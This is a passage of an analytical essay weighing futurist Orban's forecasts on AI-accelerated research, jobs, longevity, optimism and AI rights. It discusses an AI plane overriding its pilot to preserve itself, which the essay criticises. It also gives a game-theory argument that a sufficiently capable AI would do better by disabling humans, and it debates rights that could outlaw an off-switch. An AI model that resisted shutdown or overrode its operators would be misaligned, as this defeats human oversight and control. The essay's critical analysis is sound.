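Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimates how much AI must help researchers for the pace of progress to double (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from better software and more computing power for training, and their growth rates are added together. If the two rates were equal before and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If computing power contributed half as much as software, the factor is 2.5.

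Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so making software progress two to three times faster requires researchers to work four to nine times faster. Cotra raised this estimate to roughly ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. These figures are high, and Cotra's depends heavily on the assumed square root.

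METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a narrower question directly and found a smaller number, a 1.8-fold speed-up. People had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those who used the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot with one task. It compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people worked with AI than they would have without it.

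This is a large part of what Orban predicted. AI now helps to build better AI at a measurable rate, but people still work on each new version, and the assessment does not show models producing their successors by themselves. The 1.9-fold figure compares one period with the one before it, so it does not show whether the pace will keep rising. It might, because if AI produced most of the speed-up, better AI should produce more. But Cotra points out that AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace, because each further improvement takes more work to find.

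Research also includes work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports a test of six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

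### How his timing compares with other forecasts

Other forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, came to expect autonomous coding later than the scenario did. After the November assessment, many forecasters shortened their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged the speed-up to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, and thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Orban's "these very months" was earlier than even these forecasts, though perhaps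 by only a year.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such extrapolations are badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. He derived time horizons at 80% success from benchmark scores, and for the same models these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would delay Orban's singularity by only about 20 months, since it is about five doublings at four months each. A widening gap would be more damaging to the forecast, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But he had little data from Anthropic, which is where METR found the acceleration.

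The evidence from Anthropic fits Orban's "rolling transformation", in which organizations spread and scale AI long before anyone fully understands it. The pace of progress roughly doubled while people kept doing the research, which looks more like a rolling transformation than a phase change completed within a few months. Todd's milestone, AI leading a company's research, would test Orban's claim by the middle of 2027.

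## What Orban expects life with advanced AI to be like

Orban expects people to flourish because of the singularity, whenever it comes. In his Dubai keynote, he said AI and robots will give people "new degrees of freedom", meaning more kinds of life they can realistically choose. Someone might become a rock star in their sixties, or go to space. He thinks too many people today live almost like zombies, and hopes they will become "luminaries", his word for people who design lives worth living.

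In *Guest on The Futurists Live*, a 2024 conversation with the futurist Brett King, Orban described making a music video with AI tools in two or three hours. He had never expressed himself artistically before, though both his parents are artists.

### Work, income and human worth

Orban expects AI and robots to run much of the economy and to multiply its output several times over. In *Humanoid Robots and the Future of Labor*, he discussed humanoid robots with Adam Dorr of the think tank RethinkX, who expects factories to be making a billion of them a year within 10 to 15 years. Dorr argued that even a robot costing $200,000 could compete with human workers. If it worked for 20,000 hours, for example, it would cost $10 an hour before electricity and repairs.

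Orban usually answers fears about jobs by saying that the economy is not a zero-sum game, because nobody would trade without expecting to gain. That is true of the people who make the trade. When a freight company buys self-driving trucks, the company and the manufacturer both gain, but the drivers who lose their jobs had no part in the deal and can end up poorer even as the economy grows.

Orban has taken this problem seriously at times. In the conversation with King, he imagined convoys of ten trucks with one driver, which would eliminate 90% of the jobs, and called it "laughably offensive" to expect truck drivers, whose median age he put at 50, to become web developers. His emphasis had changed by June 2026, when he told Adnkronos that the real risk is a mismatch between people's training and the available work, that new tasks appear faster than anyone can name them, and that people should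 experiment and keep learning. This is sensible advice for a student, but for the truck drivers it comes close to the answer he had rejected two years earlier.

He also expects education to change. According to the headline of Adnkronos' *Maturità?* (2026), degrees will face a crisis from 2030, and schools and universities will be "fluid" by 2040.

For people without jobs, Orban suggests an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. He doesn't say how large it would be or how to pay for it. Economic growth would make a fixed payment easier to fund. A payment equal to a fifth of today's output per person would take 20% of the economy now, but only 4% if the economy grew fivefold. However, people who lived on it would then have only 4% of the average output per person. King raised a similar worry when he said that a basic income could create a permanent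 lower class. If the payment rose with average output, it would always take 20% of the economy, so growth wouldn't make it easier to fund.

King also said that in about 70 trials, people on a basic income started businesses at three times the usual rate. That fits Orban's hope that people with security will try more things, although people may behave differently when the payments are permanent and everyone gets them.

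Orban described the American social contract as brutal because it equates a person's value with their economic output. He expects people will one day find this idea as barbaric as they now find slavery. He said that the question of how to live with purpose and dignity deserves as much effort as building the technology, and admitted that he gives it too little attention himself. He also gave a practical reason for helping people who feel anxious about AI, which is that if its supporters ignore them, enough of them may become radical to stop technological progress altogether.

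### Longer lives and closer links with machines

In the June interview, Orban predicted cures for Alzheimer's disease and diabetes, and decades of extra healthy life. His main evidence was a single-injection treatment for pancreatic cancer which, he said, had produced complete remission and was now in trials. Even if it works, medicine is still far from adding decades of life. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age would add about eight years of life. Adding 24 years would require cutting the risk to an eighth, and to do that medicine would have to prevent or cure most of the major causes of death, or slow aging.

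Orban now measures his age against a thousand-year lifespan, which would make him 6% of the way through life at 60. But he pointed out to King that nobody can learn what 200-year-old people need, or how they would affect society, until such people exist, which will take at least another century.

Orban expects brain–computer interfaces to spread from patients to healthy people. Some people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, already use implants to write with their thoughts, and a computer speaks the words in a copy of their old voice. He thinks healthy people will want implants too, because typing and talking are slow ways to exchange information with an AI.

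Orban's best-known argument for this draws on a chip the size of a grain of rice that he had implanted in his hand about fifteen years ago. It can open doors and pay for coffee in a suitably equipped building. He notes that contactless payment has since gone from exotic to ordinary. But it became ordinary through phones and cards, and he himself says that a phone is more convenient at a café. If function matters more than form, as he argues, glasses or earphones may give people most of the benefit of a brain implant without surgery.

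Longer lives could also make people less suited to the world Orban expects. A living body is homeostatic, meaning it keeps itself stable while its surroundings vary within limits. In his example, a migrating herd can walk a little further each year to find food, but if one year it has to cross an ocean, all the animals die. He calls an entity "homeodynamic" if it can keep its identity while its surroundings change rapidly. He thinks AIs are much better at this than people, and that homeodynamic entities will dominate the world in much less than a hundred years. Medicine that keeps people as they are helps them stay homeostatic.

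Orban doesn't explain what "identity" means here. An AI system might replace its hardware, code and most of its knowledge. If its goals are what make it the same system, a homeodynamic AI can change everything except its goals, which is dangerous if people gave it the wrong ones. If its goals can change too, a system that is safe today may not be safe after it adapts.

### The argument for optimism

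When the interviewer called his view very optimistic, Orban replied that an optimist who is right makes things better for everyone, and a pessimist who is right makes them worse. So if we are going to be right, he said, "we might as well be optimists".

The argument leaves out the cases in which people are wrong. Suppose that an optimist tries something risky and a pessimist does not:

| | The attempt would succeed | The attempt would fail |
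|---|---|---|
| Optimist, who tries | Right: gets the gain | Wrong: suffers the loss |
| Pessimist, who does not try | Wrong: misses the gain | Right: avoids the loss |

Orban compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, but they describe different worlds, and people can't choose between worlds by choosing an attitude. Within each column, the optimist does better if the attempt would succeed, and otherwise the pessimist does.

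So the choice depends on the odds and the stakes. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, brings a gain $G$ when it succeeds and causes a loss $L$ when it fails, trying is worthwhile on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

A 10% chance of success is enough to justify a risk when the possible gain is 10 and the possible loss is 1, but if the possible loss is 1,000, the chance has to exceed 99%.

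Orban replies that beliefs help to bring about their own outcomes. Someone who expects to fail will not try, and so will accomplish nothing. This argument works well for startups. If success gains 10 and failure loses 1, confidence that raises a founder's chance of success from 5% to 15% turns a bad bet into a good one. Orban adds that modern societies no longer send failed entrepreneurs to debtors' prison, which helps keep the loss $L$ small.

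The reply holds when the outcome depends on the believer's own effort and failure is survivable. It is much weaker when applied to advanced AI. If the possible loss is 1,000, raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% doesn't come close to justifying the attempt. Believing that an AI system is safe does not make it safe, and may make it less safe if developers run fewer tests because they expect to find no problems.

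Orban himself gave the best counterexample in Dubai, where he said that frightening stories sometimes become "self-preventing prophecies". A pessimist who warns of a disaster early enough for others to prevent it turns out to be wrong, and makes things better for everyone. He also praised people for building telescopes to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which nobody would do without taking a bad outcome seriously. He seems to value most the belief that effort matters, which a person can hold while thinking the danger is large.

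### Whether everyone benefits

In 2025 Orban ran an online survey about AI, which drew 23 respondents. In *The AI Paradox Report* (Orban, 2025), he classified 14 of them, or 61%, as people who benefit personally from AI but worry about its effect on society. Five saw little benefit for themselves or society, three saw benefits for both, and one saw a benefit only for society. The respondents worried most about the loss of shared truth (7.0 on a ten-point scale) and economic inequality (6.9), and least about lost jobs (4.1).

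With so few respondents, even a random sample would give the 61% a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 78%. All of them were early adopters, so the survey is weak evidence about people who avoid AI. The report also describes a "longitudinal" trend in which respondents grew happier with AI for themselves and gloomier about society as they used it more. But it mentions only one survey, so the early part of the trend probably relies on respondents' memories. Orban discloses that he used GPT-5, Claude Opus and other AI tools for much of the analysis.

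In Dubai he argued that the respondents' views were paradoxical, because if each of us benefits individually, society must benefit too, "as long as we want it to". This is true if "benefits" means that each person ends up better off after counting everyone's use of AI. But the respondents may have meant only that their own use helps them. Suppose that 100 people write with AI and each gains 3 points of convenience, but each person's use takes 0.05 points away from every member of the group because people can no longer trust what they read. Each person then gains 3 points and loses 5. Anyone who stopped would lose 3 points and regain only 0.05, so all 100 can truthfully say that using AI benefits them. The respondents' top worry, about shared truth, concerns this kind of harm. Orban handles the result better in his written report than in his keynote, since in the report he calls the respondents'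 view informed concern and denies that they were contradicting themselves.

Orban argues that billionaires don't have better smartphones than anyone else, so everyone has the same basic opportunities and imagination makes the difference. Phones do give billions of people tools that no one had a generation ago. Orban mentioned a 15-year-old in Pakistan who didn't speak English but interviewed him in it by having ChatGPT spell out the questions phonetically. But a billionaire can also hire staff, pay for thousands of AI agents and live for years without income. When King relayed a viewer's worry about elites, Orban replied that the viewer was already part of the elite because he had internet access, curiosity and critical thinking. That may have encouraged the viewer, but it doesn't help people who lack those things.

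Orban contradicted the claim later in the same June interview, when he said that Europe cannot have sovereign AI because it would need to invest a hundred to a thousand times what it does now. If capital determines which continents can build advanced AI, it probably also affects who profits from it. But he added that widespread benefits depend on political choices about how to distribute the gains, which is a much stronger position than his claim about phones.

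Orban also told the Dubai audience that our most dangerous enemies "are not smart machines, but dumb machines". Road accidents kill over a million people a year, and he thinks self-driving cars could prevent most of those deaths. He is right that such cars don't need to be perfect. Out of every million deaths, cars that were 5% safer would prevent 50,000, and cars that were ten times safer would prevent 900,000.

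In his other, more troubling example, Orban wants a plane that can refuse when a suicidal pilot orders it to crash into a mountain, and tell the pilot that it does not want to die. Such a plane would have saved lives on the Germanwings flight that a co-pilot deliberately crashed in 2015, killing 150 people. But it would also override people to preserve itself, which is one of the things AI safety researchers fear most. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic system on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings while the pilots fought it, and 346 people died. Orban could fairly call that system dumb, but it was deadly because it had the power to override the pilots, and smarter machines will get more of that power. The death toll so far also can't settle the comparison between dumb and smart machines, because highly capable AI has been around for only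 a few years.

### What the 2015 book assumed about cooperation

Orban responded to the fear of smart machines in his 2015 book. According to his 2026 blog post on the book, he assumed that sufficiently advanced intelligences would recognize the value of cooperation, pluralism and shared goals.

It is not enough to recognize that value. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, uses game theory to argue that under today's laws, people and AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if they cooperated than if they fought, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and a more intelligent player would see this sooner.

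Repeating the game can change the result. In a textbook version, each side gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both attack, and a side that attacks a cooperating partner gets 5. Suppose one attack ends cooperation for good, and the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Cooperating is then worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total and attacking is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperating is at least as good when $\delta$ is at least one half. Now suppose one side becomes strong enough to disable the other permanently and take at least 3 points alone in every later round. Attacking is then better at any value of $\delta$. In this model, cooperation lasts only while each side needs the other or can punish it, and an AI far more capable than people might not need them for long. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have different payoffs, but intelligence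 alone doesn't make an AI care about people.

Orban has since changed his mind about the assumption, writing in the 2026 post that it needs "far more rigorous treatment" because ten years of watching algorithms amplify bad incentives in human institutions had made the problem clear. He now calls alignment "an engineering, economic, and institutional problem", and says a new book would treat it as institutional design and not just as a property of models. He adds that the old book mostly left out the concentration of capital, platform power and competition between countries, though he doesn't see these gaps as failures.

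This is a big improvement, but he hasn't applied it to the rest of his argument. In the June interview he warned that a country that chooses to slow down will make itself poor. If governments and companies believe that, they have a reason to skip safety work that would delay them, which is the sort of economic incentive he now considers part of the problem. Institutions also depend on engineering, because an auditor can't enforce a rule that AI systems must be aligned without some way to tell which ones are.

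### Regulation and rights for AIs

Orban's policy proposals follow from his distrust of central planning. He told King that governments often make "tragically stupid decisions" and that people and governments adapt better when they can evaluate those decisions quickly. In his 2025 paper on jolting technologies, he recommended monitoring, regulatory sandboxes (in which companies test products under supervision and looser rules), sunset clauses (which make laws expire unless renewed) and rapid response teams. These ideas are reasonable for a field that changes quickly, but the monitoring would need a better alarm than his own jolt detector, because most of the detector's alarms could be false if real jolts are rare.

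In June 2026 Adnkronos quoted Orban as saying that the EU's AI Act is "the opposite of what is needed" because it blocks experimentation. That seems too strong, since the Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which Orban recommends, and exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. He has a better case about the cost of compliance. In May, EU lawmakers had agreed to change the Act, and DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) called the deal the first real political acknowledgment that the original law had caused major problems for companies in regulated sectors.

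Orban also supports rights for AIs. On 22 May 2026 he gave a talk at Bicocca in Milan called "Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms", on what his website calls "the rights of AIs as a path to flourishing in the 21st century". *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a related plan for "non-human corporations" in June.

The Virginia Law Review article describes one way such rights could help people. It proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and a side that attacked would lose future trades. In the game above, these rights would raise $\delta$.

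Critics reply that rights would make AI harder to control. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's most advanced systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems increasingly work as swarms. Others fear that a right to exist would outlaw an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that US law could still allow people to suspend a dangerous system, as long as they stored its weights and state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good answer if people are still able to suspend the system.

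The strongest objection to legal personhood for AIs is probably that they are so cheap to create and copy. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that treats personhood as a form of limited liability. If a company with $10 million runs 100 AI agents and one of them causes $5 million of damage, the victim can recover all of it. But if the company first makes each agent a separate legal person with $100,000, the victim can recover only 2%.

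Insurance may not solve this, because many agents run on the same model. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of causing harm in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, give or take 20. If the harm comes from a single defect in the model, the insurer may get no claims for years and then 10,000 at once.

The case for giving AIs rights to keep the peace is also weaker because AIs are cheap to copy. The threat of losing future trades deters only an entity that will be around to make them, and an owner can abandon an AI entity with a bad reputation and create another for almost nothing. Zucca concludes that the most important incentive is that of the model's developer, who under current rules pays for only a small part of the harm caused by the model's defects. Rights for AIs would therefore do little for human safety unless the law also made developers pay for much more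 of that harm.
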